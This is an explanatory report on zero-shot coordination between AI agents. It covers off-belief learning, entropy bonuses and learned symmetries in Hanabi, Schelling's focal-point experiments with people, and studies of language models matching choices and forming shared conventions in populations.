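The reason can be seen by working backwards from the last move. No moves follow it, and the reference policy determines what the agent should believe, so the value of every action is fixed. Those values fix the policy for the last move, which fixes the values for the move before it, and so on to the start. This reasoning has no starting point in self-play, because what an agent should believe about its partner's past actions depends on the policy that the two are still learning.

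Developers don't even need to agree on a particular random policy. Any reference that ignores private information gives the same result.

#### Adding conventions back in

In Hanabi, agents that took each hint at its literal meaning averaged 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. So a team can get almost 21 of the 25 points without any conventions, and the elaborate codes of self-play agents add only about 3.

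Hu and colleagues recovered most of those 3 points by repeating the procedure. The second level uses the first as its reference policy, so it is trained as if its partner's past hints were sensible rather than random. The third level uses the second, and so on. The agents use conventions again, but each level's conventions follow from the level below rather than from chance.

The researchers also tested the agents with three unfamiliar kinds of partner. One was an other-play agent that hinted mostly by rank. Another had received extra rewards for colour hints early in training. The third had learned to imitate human players from games on a board-game website.

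| Two-player Hanabi | Same method, other seeds | Rank-hinting agent | Colour-hinting agent | Imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-play does well with the rank-hinting agent because that agent came from the same set of other-play runs, but it does very badly with the colour-hinting agent. Other-play agents from different seeds played well together, which had hidden how strongly they depended on one style of hinting. Off-belief learning performs more evenly across partners, though its higher levels do slightly worse with the rank-hinting agent and better with all the others.

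#### What off-belief learning needs, and where it fails

To train this way, a developer needs a model that estimates the hidden state of the game from an agent's observations, and a simulator that can continue play from that estimate. Both are easy to arrange for a card game but would be much harder for a robot among strangers in a real building.

The proof also requires players to take turns. In a game with a single simultaneous move, off-belief learning is the same as self-play, since there are no past actions to reinterpret. The researchers suggest putting the simultaneous moves in an artificial order and hiding each move until everyone has acted. In the corridor, the robot listed second would then assume that the first had moved at random, and would slow down. The first robot, expecting this, would get 4 whatever it did. The order therefore decides which robot yields, and the method works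 only if both developers use the same order. If each robot assumed it was first, neither would have a reason to prefer any action, and they might well crash.

Treating past actions as random can also waste useful information. In the game with three levers and two rounds, off-belief agents pull at random in both rounds, even after they have matched. They average two thirds of a match over the two rounds, compared with four thirds for other-play agents. This is under-coordination, a failure to use or form an available convention. Chirra and colleagues make the same criticism of existing methods more generally, saying that agents trained with them follow fixed strategies and don't form conventions with a new partner during play.

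The guarantee of a single answer depends on how well the agents are trained. In the cat-and-dog game, the higher levels began to differ between runs because some situations came up so rarely that the agents learned little about them, and each level amplified the errors of the one below.

### Strong entropy regularisation

Entropy regularisation, the bonus for unpredictable choices, needs neither a list of symmetries nor a simulator that can start from imagined states. It also takes less computing time. Forkel and colleagues report that one two-player Hanabi run with it took more than 40 hours on a single graphics processor, while a six-level run of off-belief learning took more than 240.

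In Hanabi, off-belief learning and training with a larger entropy bonus score almost the same in cross-play. With two players, the researchers' own version of off-belief learning averaged 24.30, just behind the entropy agents. With three players it averaged 24.47, slightly ahead of the entropy agents until a different network raised their score to 24.55. These scores are close to the maximum of 25, so Hanabi may no longer be hard enough to separate good methods.

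Agents trained to behave erratically end up playing well because the bonus keeps their actions ranked by expected value. Where training settles, an agent's preference for each action (before conversion to a probability) equals the action's expected value divided by the size of the bonus, up to a constant. A large bonus therefore brings the preferences closer together without changing their order. After training, the developer makes the agent always take its most probable action, which is the one with the highest expected value alongside an erratic partner.

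The theorem behind the method originally covered training in small steps with noisy estimates, which is how people train agents in practice. Forkel and colleagues later found a mistake in that part of the proof. They still believe the original claim, but the theorem now covers only an idealised process that follows the exact slope continuously.

In the two-stage lever game, a training rule that guarantees compatibility can also lower the score. Training can always settle on pulling at random in both rounds, and by the theorem, it can settle nowhere else if the bonus is large enough. Every run would then learn to pull at random, even after a match. Agents from different runs would be compatible but average 0, while two agents that both repeat a matching pull would average 0.5. Taking the most probable action after training doesn't help, because the two levers are equally probable.

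Off-belief learning would do better than a large entropy bonus in the cat-and-dog game where showing the animal loses 8 points, so neither method is always better than the other. A large entropy bonus makes Alice end that game for 1 point. Off-belief reasoning would lead her to show the animal and earn 10 − 8 = 2 points, because she would expect Bob to guess correctly after seeing it.

### Learning the symmetries

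Other-play does not need a list of symmetries if each developer's system learns them. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes how to do this and broadens what counts as a symmetry. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling that turns every optimal self-play policy into an equally good one. The definition uses policies that still explore a little, so that it covers situations the best players would never reach. All ordinary symmetries qualify, but so do others. For example, if two conventions earn the same total reward by different routes through a game, a relabelling that swaps them can count even if it does not preserve the game's rules.

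Other-play with no relabellings is just self-play, while using every conceivable relabelling trains the agent to play with a partner that acts at random. A useful set includes only the conventions that a competent stranger might have learned.

In the Hanabi experiment, each developer's procedure was as follows:

1. Train six ordinary self-play policies.
2. Pick 64 random swaps of two actions, and for each one train a network to relabel observations so that the six policies still score well.
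3. Keep the 11 relabellings that best preserve the scores.
4. Train five new policies by other-play with those relabellings, and deploy the one that scores highest.

Five agents trained independently this way averaged 21.64 in cross-play, against 8.61 for other-play with the 120 colour rearrangements and 4.02 for plain self-play. The learned set was much smaller but more useful, presumably because it covered differences in strategy as well as colour.

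The developers never exchange their policies or the relabellings they learn, so the method respects the terms of zero-shot coordination. But it depends on the policies each developer starts with. If six self-play runs miss a convention that is common elsewhere, the relabellings may miss it too. The method also fails in the two-lever, two-round game, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns repeating into switching. A smaller gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't always mean better agents. In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8 while self-play fell from 162 to 28.

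### What developers still have to agree on

A training rule helps separately trained agents coordinate only if their developers choose the same one. The rank-hinting agent trained by other-play and the fourth level of off-belief learning each score above 21 with agents of their own kind, but only 14.46 with each other. Choosing a training rule is therefore also a coordination game, although developers can communicate with each other about the choice.

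Developers would also need to settle some of the details. Forkel and colleagues paired Hanabi agents trained with entropy bonuses of different sizes and found them almost perfectly compatible when both bonuses were large and fairly similar. Networks without memory needed much larger bonuses than networks with memory. The right size varies from game to game, but a developer can look for it without consulting other developers by training several agents with each setting and checking whether their self-play and cross-play scores match.

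An instruction to "reward entropy" could also cause trouble, because two engineers could follow it faithfully and get opposite effects. In one common reading, the bonus affects only the choice an agent is making now. In the other, an agent also gains by steering towards situations where it can act unpredictably later. Forkel and colleagues prove their theorem for the first reading and give a counterexample for the second. In the counterexample, matching leads to an extra round with ten meaningless options, so a larger bonus gives agents more reason to settle on a private convention.

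This is why the August 2026 comparison of other-play implementations by Wolski and colleagues is useful. They trained 176 policies using 22 implementations, which covered three kinds of network and two sizes of entropy bonus. The implementations also varied in eight other details, including the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights, the number of layers and how much future rewards count. The researchers kept 11 implementations, all of which had averaged a score of at least 5 in self-play.

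| | Average cross-play score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The filter that removed half of the implementations uses only self-play scores, so a developer could apply it without any contact with others. Seeds still mattered after filtering, since three of the eight seeds in one of the remaining implementations produced noticeably weaker agents.

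Changing the implementation added no measurable incompatibility beyond what already existed between seeds, but the agents may still not have been fully compatible. In results that Chirra and colleagues collect, other-play agents in Yokai score 6.6 in self-play and 4.8 in cross-play.

Wolski and colleagues tested only other-play, so it is unclear whether their result would hold for off-belief learning, where errors can build up from level to level. They also did not vary the list of symmetries, the part of other-play that depends most on human judgement. For example, one engineer might treat left and right as interchangeable in a corridor, while another might leave that symmetry out because the doors all open on one side. The first engineer's robots would slow down, while the second's might learn to keep to one side.

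## How people match choices without talking

People who need to match a stranger's choice search the names, the layout and the setting for something that makes one option stand out, and they often settle on the same one. Other-play, in contrast, is designed to ignore the names of interchangeable options, such as "heads" and "tails".

The economist Thomas Schelling gathered some of the best-known evidence on how people match choices without talking in the 1950s. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, gives the answers of about 40 people who each tried to match the others.

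| Task | Answers |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Circle 7, 100, 13, 26, 99 or 555 | 37 of 41 circled one of the first three, with 7 just ahead of 100 |
| Tick a square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the top left |
| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name an amount of money | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
| Split $100 into piles A and B | 36 of 41 split it evenly |

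Schelling also asked where people would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he asked them to guess the time as well, nearly all chose noon.

Schelling called options like these focal points. They have to be both prominent and unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads.

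It proved hard to write a question with no focal point. In one task, people tried to vote with the majority in the second round of an election, after two candidates had tied for the lead with 28 votes each. Schelling expected the tie to make this difficult, but 16 of 18 people voted for Jones, apparently because Jones was listed before the other leader.

Schelling described the sample as unscientific, and it was rather uniform. In an interview with Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he recalled that many respondents were students at Yale. Male students in New England often met their dates from women's colleges in New York, and the trains all went to Grand Central. When he tried the question on later students, they almost never answered Grand Central.

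### Picking compared with matching

Schelling's counts don't show whether people were coordinating or had similar tastes, since someone with no reason to match anyone may also tend to say "heads". To separate the two, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who answered however they liked with people rewarded for matching. When asked for any day of the year, 6 per cent of the first group wrote 25 December, compared with 44 per cent of the second, as reported in Rasmusen (2017), *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*.

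The effect on matching is larger than those percentages suggest, because both people have to choose the date. Two people from the first group would both write 25 December about 0.4 per cent of the time (0.06²), and two from the second group about 19 per cent of the time (0.44²).

Researchers usually report such results with the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. If *n* people answer a question and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

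CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [ n(n − 1) ]

Suppose ten people each choose one of four cities, and the cities get six, two, one and one votes. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 32/90, or about 0.36. People choosing at random would match a quarter of the time. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalised version, here 1.42, which makes questions with different numbers of options easier to compare. Random choice gives 1 on average.

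For Schelling's coin question, the index is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random choice. In the grid, the top-left square alone contributes 0.34, compared with 0.06 for random choice among 16 squares. The grid is therefore the more impressive result, even though a smaller share of people chose the most popular answer.

### Reasoning in levels and reasoning as a team

Economists have two main explanations for how people find the same option. The first is that people reason in levels. People at the lowest level pick whatever appeals to them. People at the next level choose what they think the lowest level picks most often, and people at higher levels match that choice. In one version, cognitive hierarchy theory, each person expects to meet a mix of people from the lower levels. When the only aim is to match, everyone above the lowest level chooses the option they believe the lowest level picks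 most often.

Hu and colleagues tried a similar scheme in Hanabi, but their lowest level acted at random, so the next level had nothing to copy. When people choose freely, they favor some options, and other people can often guess which ones.

The other explanation is team reasoning, in which each person asks which rule would work best if everyone followed it, and then follows that rule. Suppose two people have to name the same holiday destination from a list of three tropical islands and one mountain village. People picking freely would choose each island 30 per cent of the time and the village 10 per cent of the time. Two people reasoning in levels would each choose an island but have no way to choose among the three, so they would match one time in three. If two people reasoning as a team both follow the rule "choose the odd one out", they will always match on the village, even if neither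 wants to go there.

Schelling described a numerical version of this problem in which two players choose among four options, and matching pays 10 on three of them and 9 on the fourth. He thought the 9 might be the natural solution if nothing else distinguishes the options, because it is unique. Hu and colleagues' lever game is a larger version of the same problem. Other-play selects the 0.9 lever much as a team reasoner would, by comparing how well each rule does when both players follow it.

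The result for 25 December fits both explanations. It could be the most popular free pick, at only 6 per cent, or it could be the answer to "which date would work best for us?" Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, therefore tested the theories with experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There were 14 multiple-choice questions for each city and around 50 participants, according to Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, who have since put the same questions to language models. Participants worked under one of three instructions:

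- "Pick": choose any answer.
- "Guess": guess what a randomly paired participant would choose.
- "Coordinate": try to choose the same answer as a partner.

The "guess" instruction distinguishes the theories. People who reason in levels should give much the same answers under "guess" and "coordinate", because they try to match someone by predicting that person's choice. Under "coordinate", people who reason as a team may switch to an option that few would pick or guess, if it stands out from the others.

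Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in one experiment and for cognitive hierarchy theory in the other. Aharon and colleagues later sorted the answers by what made the chosen options stand out. In Amsterdam, people tended to choose extreme options when told to "pick" or "guess". When told to "coordinate", they moved to a different kind of option and matched more often. Team reasoning explains this shift more easily than cognitive hierarchy theory does.

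The payoffs also affect how people reason. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) studied games with three ways to match, two of which were interchangeable, so the third was always best for a team. Team reasoning was more common when the third option paid the players more equally than the other two. It was less common when both players would have earned more by matching on either of the other two. The unique lever in the lever game likewise pays less than the other nine, so people might not solve that game as reliably as other-play does.

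Models of reasoning in levels have trouble explaining choices outside matching games. Wolff (2017) describes an attempt to fit one such model to three kinds of game at once: those where both players want to match, those where both want to differ, and hide-and-seek, where one wants to match and the other wants to differ. The model could not fit all three if its lowest-level players behaved the same way in each.

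People also seem to vary the rules they use to find a standout option. *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2017) found that people matched more often when they could name anything than when they had to choose from a fixed list. But any one of the identified rules would have produced more matches with the fixed list if everyone had followed it. The advantage of free choice must therefore have come from the mix of rules that people used.

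### When one side gains more

In Schelling's coin question, both people gained equally from a match. He also tried a version in which matching on heads paid $3 to player A and $2 to player B, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's still chose heads. Schelling concluded that the disadvantaged player often accepts the focal point, because insisting on the better prize would leave both with nothing.

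With unequal prizes, an A and a B drawn at random from these groups would match 58 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent when the prizes were equal. A stronger focal point helped more in a game where three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order, and the player whose letter came first won the most. Most people in each role chose alphabetical order, so three players drawn at random, one from each role, would all have written ABC about 55 per cent of the time. If each player had picked an order at random, all three would have matched less than 3 per cent of the time.

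Later evidence was less encouraging than Schelling's. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that even a very small difference between players' payoffs can stop them from matching on a label that works well when payoffs are equal.

One possible explanation is that people reason in levels. Suppose each player at the lowest level picks the option that pays them more. A level-one player expects their partner to do this, so they choose the partner's favourite. A level-two player expects their partner to reason at level one, so they choose their own favourite. Two players at the same level therefore fail to match, but a level-one player and a level-two player succeed. If a fraction *s* of people are at level one and the rest are at level two, the chance of a match is 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is never more than half. This chance doesn't depend on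 the size of the pay difference, so a difference of one cent could reduce matching as much as a difference of one dollar if it was enough to draw people's attention away from the label.

### The best outcome and the safest one

People may fail to match choices even when they all prefer the same match. The standard example is Lewis's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can catch rabbits alone. The table shows one hunter's payoffs, and the other's are the mirror image.

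| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 10 | 0 |
| **Hunt rabbits** | 7 | 7 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both hunters hunt stag and one where both hunt rabbits. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that both hunters earn more in it than in the other. Hunting rabbits is risk-dominant. For a symmetric two-player game, Rasmusen defines the risk-dominant choice as the one a player would make if the other player were equally likely to choose either option. Hunting stag would then earn 5 on average, less than the 7 from hunting rabbits. If rabbits were worth only 4, hunting stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

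Rasmusen describes two lines of theory that favour the risk-dominant choice. In one, players in a large population meet in pairs, and strategies that earn more become more common. In the other, known as global games, the players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. A hunter who sees signs that the stag may have gone will hunt rabbits. A hunter who sees slightly better signs still worries that the partner saw the worse ones, so hunts rabbits too. The same reasoning applies to hunters who see better and better signs, until the stag is promising enough to be worth hunting at even odds that the partner will join.

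Schelling noticed that a safer option can also serve as a signal. In one of his games, two players each choose the first or second option, and a match on either pays them 10. If their choices differ, the player who chose the second option gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A cautious player would choose the second option to be sure of getting at least 5. But Schelling suggested that players might instead use the 5 as a clue to which option they should both choose, without expecting to receive it.

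He also proposed telling these motives apart by changing the consolation prize and asking players what they would pay to play. Suppose someone offers $9.50 when the prize is $5, $8.65 when it is $1, and only $5 when there is none. The $8.65 offer implies that this player is 85 per cent sure the partner will choose the second option, even when the prize is only $1. The prize matters to this player mainly because it distinguishes one option from the other.

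Larger groups have more trouble reaching the best outcome. In a minimum-effort game, each person chooses a level of effort, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest level anyone chooses. Suppose people choose a number from 1 to 7 and earn twice the lowest number in the group minus their own. They earn 7 each if everyone chooses 7, but only 1 each if everyone chooses 1. Someone who chooses 7 while another person chooses 1 loses 5.

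If the only likely choices are 7 and 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile when the chance that everyone else also chooses 7 is above half. With one partner who is 90 per cent likely to choose 7, it is clearly the better choice. With 15 others who are each 90 per cent likely to choose 7, the chance that all of them do is only 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent, so it makes sense to choose 1. Choosing 7 would be worth the risk only if each of the 15 were more than 95 per cent likely to choose it.

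In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) found that groups playing a game of this kind moved towards the cautious outcome, which was worse for everyone. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (2011) describes such failures as routine. In its experiments, a credible instruction to aim for the best outcome solved the problem in groups whose members stayed together.

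### What machines would need in common

Some focal points come from the payoffs alone. The odd lever stands out even to an agent that has never heard of Christmas or Grand Central Station, as long as its training leads it to look for unique options. But most of Schelling's examples depend on labels or experience. He noted that a game with no clues would need perfectly symmetrical payoffs and labels scrambled separately for each player. Other-play scrambles the labels on purpose, which also prevents agents from using labels their partner would have understood.

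To use labels as people do, agents would need a shared set of meanings. A high coordination index within one group doesn't show that another group has the same set. Suppose 90 per cent of one group would choose Christmas Day and 10 per cent New Year's Day, and a second group has the reverse proportions. Two people from the same group match 82 per cent of the time, but two from different groups match only 18 per cent. For agents from different developers, the index therefore has to compare answers across developers, as cross-play does with scores.

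Each agent would also need some reason to think that its partner has the same stock of meanings. Schelling gave the example of two people trying to meet when lost in an irregularly shaped area. A mathematician might think of going to its centre of gravity, but should do so only if the other person is likely to think of it too. *Perspective taking in a novel signaling task* draws the same requirement from Lewis and the linguist Stephen Levinson. People need common ground, meaning knowledge they share and know they share, and some part of it has to stand out to all of them as the solution.

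The corridor game gives a rough idea of how sure an agent would have to be that another agent shares its convention. Suppose a robot has learned that people in its building keep to the right. It thinks there is a probability *k* that the robot ahead has learned this too, and that otherwise the other robot is equally likely to swerve either way. The chance that the other robot swerves right, if it swerves at all, is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. With the original payoffs, swerving right is better than slowing down only if that chance exceeds 0.7, which means *k* must be above 0.4. If a crash scores −100 instead of −10, *k* must be above about 0.89. In that case, two robots would slow down even if both knew the rule, if each was only 80 per cent sure that the other knew it.

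## Whether language models settle on the same choices

People match choices by drawing on shared meanings, and language models from different companies have many of these meanings in common. Their developers train them on overlapping public text and tune them in similar ways, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Some developers also train on text written by other companies' models. Two models may therefore give the same answer even if neither they nor their developers have had any contact.

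In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended questions, such as "name any city in the world", to measure how alike their answers were. There were three instructions. The first asked only for a valid answer, the second offered a reward for matching an unseen partner, and the third offered a reward for differing from one. Each model answered each question 50 times under each instruction, which gave 28,800 model answers. The table shows how often two independent answers agreed, which is the same measure as the coordination index.

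| Instruction | Two people | Two runs of one model | Pairs across all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The last column is close to a test across developers, since 107 of the 120 possible pairs of different models come from different companies. Even without a reason to match, pairs of different models agreed more often than two people who were trying to match.

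The models also changed their answers when they had to match. Asked for any positive number, they said 1 only 5.8 per cent of the time, but this rose to 78.8 per cent when the goal was to match. Two answers drawn at random would both be 1 about 0.3 per cent of the time in the first case and 62 per cent in the second. The letter "e", the most common in English text, went from the fifth most frequent answer to about half of all answers. The models moved to options that stand out, much as people moved to 25 December, and shared habits alone would not produce these shifts. Even so, if a crash scores −100, a corridor robot that is only 78.8 per cent sure of its partner's choice should slow down.

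Some models matched less often when they tried to. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 89 per cent of the time when answering freely and 79 per cent when trying to agree. The instruction to match also improved the models' written reasoning more than their results. Ballestero and colleagues had another model classify that reasoning, and the share that considered the partner's likely choice, or looked for a uniquely prominent option, rose by 68 percentage points. Agreement between runs of the same model rose by 14 points.

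Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by less than two points, and telling it that the partner was a person had no reliable effect on matching. This insensitivity is a weakness in agents that need to judge whether a stranger shares their convention.

### When agents need to make different choices

Similar agents are at a disadvantage when a safety convention requires them to act differently, such as one waiting at a junction while the other goes. Two copies of a model that always gives the same output for the same input will match perfectly when they need to, but at a perfectly symmetrical junction they would both wait or both go. At real junctions, there is usually some difference the agents can use, such as who arrived first, but they then need a shared rule for using it.

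When told to differ, two runs of the same model in the experiment still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time. Pairs of different models did so only 8 per cent of the time, so differences between developers' models help in this task. The instructions hardly affected Gemma 3 27B, whose runs agreed with each other 92 or 93 per cent of the time under all three.

Ballestero and colleagues got the models to differ more by having each one list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. Agreement between two runs of the same model fell to 12 per cent. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced agreement. But it did so under every instruction, so a higher temperature helps agents choose different answers when they need to, but makes it harder for them to choose the same one.

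### Five companies' models on 75 prompts

An informal experiment, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, compared only models from different companies: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each model received 75 short prompts and earned a point for every other model that gave the same answer, up to 4 points per prompt. GPT-5 averaged 1.84 points per prompt, and the others averaged between 1.64 and 1.71. These scores imply that two models gave the same answer to about 43 per cent of prompts, averaged across all ten pairs.

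All five models answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and all five answered "pond" to "a minor lake". Four named Springfield as a minor town in the USA. Other prompts produced idiosyncratic answers. Grok 4 answered "Grok" to "an AI model", and "llama" to "an animal" when the others chose a dog or a cat.

Some of the failures may reflect unclear prompts. Given "a rich man", for example, one model continued the phrase with "and a poor man". The experiment also didn't include a version where the models answered without trying to match, so its scores can't be used to tell whether matches came from shared habits or from coordination. Ballestero and colleagues' experiment did include that comparison, and its 52 per cent for pairs of different models is not far from the 43 per cent here, given that the questions were different.

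### Questions written for people in Amsterdam and Nottingham

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three orderings of the options. The researchers scored the answers with the normalised coordination index, on which random choice gives 1 and perfect agreement gives 5 when there are five options.

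The main comparison covers seven open models: three from Meta's Llama family, two from the Qwen family and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. The models agreed more than people did when simply picking an option. When trying to match, they did as well as people or better on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

These scores pool the answers of all seven models. If each model contributed equally, about 14 per cent of the pairs of answers came from two runs of one model, 20 per cent from different models in one family, and 65 per cent from models by different developers. Aharon and colleagues also scored two of the families separately. The table shows the results when the aim was to match, with the ordinary prompt and with a prompt about local culture.

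| Questions | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

When each family is considered separately, the Llama models beat people even on the Nottingham questions, and the Qwen models came close. The pooled models therefore seem to fail partly because different families settle on different answers, which matters when agents from several developers interact.

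On some questions, the models did not settle on the answer that people favored. Given five times of the week, people who were trying to match mostly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given five prizes, people chose money, but the models' most common answer was chocolate. From a list of years, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number.

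The researchers used GPT-5.2 to classify the options in the Nottingham questions. GPT-oss-120B heavily favoured options classed as central in some way, such as the middle of a range. People used a wider mix of cues.

More reasoning did not clearly help. Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings, and the higher settings sometimes lowered the score. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list. Since the order of the options varied between runs, two agents following that rule would match only if their lists started with the same option.

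#### What the culture prompt does

The culture prompt was more useful. For the Nottingham questions, it told the model that it came from Nottingham, that its partner was a person from Nottingham, and that it should choose with local preferences in mind. Nearly all answers to the question about times of the week were then Saturday night, and the index reached 4.74, equivalent to about 95 per cent of pairs matching. Pooled across the seven models, scores rose to the human level or above in both cities.

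The prompt works partly by giving every model the same group of people to think about. Separate developers would still have to agree to use such a prompt and name the same place in it.

The culture prompt also did not make the models interchangeable with people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from people and GPT-oss-120B, the index was lower than for people alone. In Nottingham, it was 0.87 lower when the model got the ordinary prompt and 0.49 lower when it got the culture prompt. In Amsterdam, the difference fell from 0.54 to 0.09.

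When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people and models each mostly agreed among themselves, but on different answers. People who were trying to match scored 2.88, mostly by choosing Florida. Models whose prompt recommended the most distinctive option scored 2.86, mostly by choosing Ontario, the only option outside the United States. Although the scores are almost identical, a person and a model would usually fail to match.

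#### The Bargaining Table

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. In the Bargaining Table, two players have fixed positions on a nine-by-nine board with several discs on it. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player receives its value, and otherwise both lose 20 per cent of its value.

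The rules favor greedy play. Suppose a disc is worth *v* and your partner assigns it to you with probability *q*. Claiming it earns *vq* − 0.2*v*(1 − *q*) on average, and giving it up earns −0.2*vq*. Claiming is therefore better whenever *q* is above 1/7, so giving up a disc makes sense only if you are fairly sure that your partner will claim it. A natural way to divide the discs is to give each one to the nearer player.

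The researchers matched GPT-oss-120B with recorded choices of university students. Together they earned about 61 points, compared with 51 when the students played each other. A program that always gave each disc to the nearer player reached joint totals of 66 to 76, depending on which side it played. Two players who each claimed every disc would have lost 42 points between them.

Model size made a difference here, but the amount of reasoning again made little. The smaller GPT-oss-20B scored about as well as the larger model, but its human partners averaged 19 points, compared with 32 for the larger model's partners. A developer who looked only at the model's own score would have missed this gap. The main results come from games between a model and people, so they don't show how models from two companies would divide the discs.

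### Conventions formed through repeated meetings

All the tests so far involve a single choice. If agents meet repeatedly and can see what their partners chose, they may develop a convention even when no option stands out at the start.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses the naming game to study whether language models settle on the same choices. Two agents at a time, from a population of 24, each choose one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes a record of its last five meetings but does not mention that the agent belongs to a population. The agents exchange no other messages and are not rewarded for agreement across the group.

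Even so, the populations settled on one letter. For three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds of play. Populations also settled on one letter with 200 agents and when agents could choose from all 26 letters of the alphabet.

In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 repeated their choice 99.4 per cent of the time after a first match and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a first clash. If two agents that clashed met again straight away, they would probably both switch and clash again. Meeting other partners prevents this. Once one letter becomes slightly more common, agents using it match more often and keep it, while agents using the other letter clash more often and switch to it.

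The winning choice depends on more than chance. The Llama 3.1 agents started with no significant preference between Q and M, but by their third meeting they chose M 56 per cent of the time because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had clashed twice, playing M and then Q, chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this push the whole population towards M, and a test of an agent's first choice would not reveal them.

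How strongly a population favours one letter also affects how easily a few agents can overturn a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues let a population settle on a letter, then added agents that always used the other one. Earlier experiments with people had found that a committed minority of about 25 per cent could change a group's convention. Among the models, the necessary share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. The 2 per cent figure comes from populations of 48, where it represents one agent. In Llama 3.1 populations, the agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed minority.

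#### Larger groups and opposite conventions

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the game to much larger populations. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words for every possible memory, then simulated agents with those probabilities. Early luck could decide which word won in small groups, but the same word won every time in larger groups that reached agreement. The group size at which this happened ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

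Groups sometimes settled on a different word from the one that individual agents preferred. Given the words "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Different models also settled on opposite conventions. Populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on the word "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had started with nearly the same preferences. If the choice were which side of a corridor to keep to, robots from the two groups would collide when they first met. A company that tested a large fleet of its own agents would see the same convention every time and might wrongly conclude that it was universal.

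#### Following a visible majority

In the naming game, agents see only their own partners' choices. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; revised version published in *Science Advances*, 2026) describes agents that see everyone's choices. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents see a list of all the others' current choices and choose again. According to ScienceAlert, a news site, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

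Most of the models followed the majority anyway, and a single number described how strongly. Let *m* be the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, so that *m* = 0.2 means a split of 60 to 40. The chance that the next agent chooses the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½ [ 1 + tanh(βm) ]

where β is the "majority force". With β = 1 and a 60–40 split, the next agent joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time, which leaves the split roughly as it was. With β = 3, it does so about 77 per cent of the time, and the majority grows. A lead can therefore sustain itself only if β is above 1.

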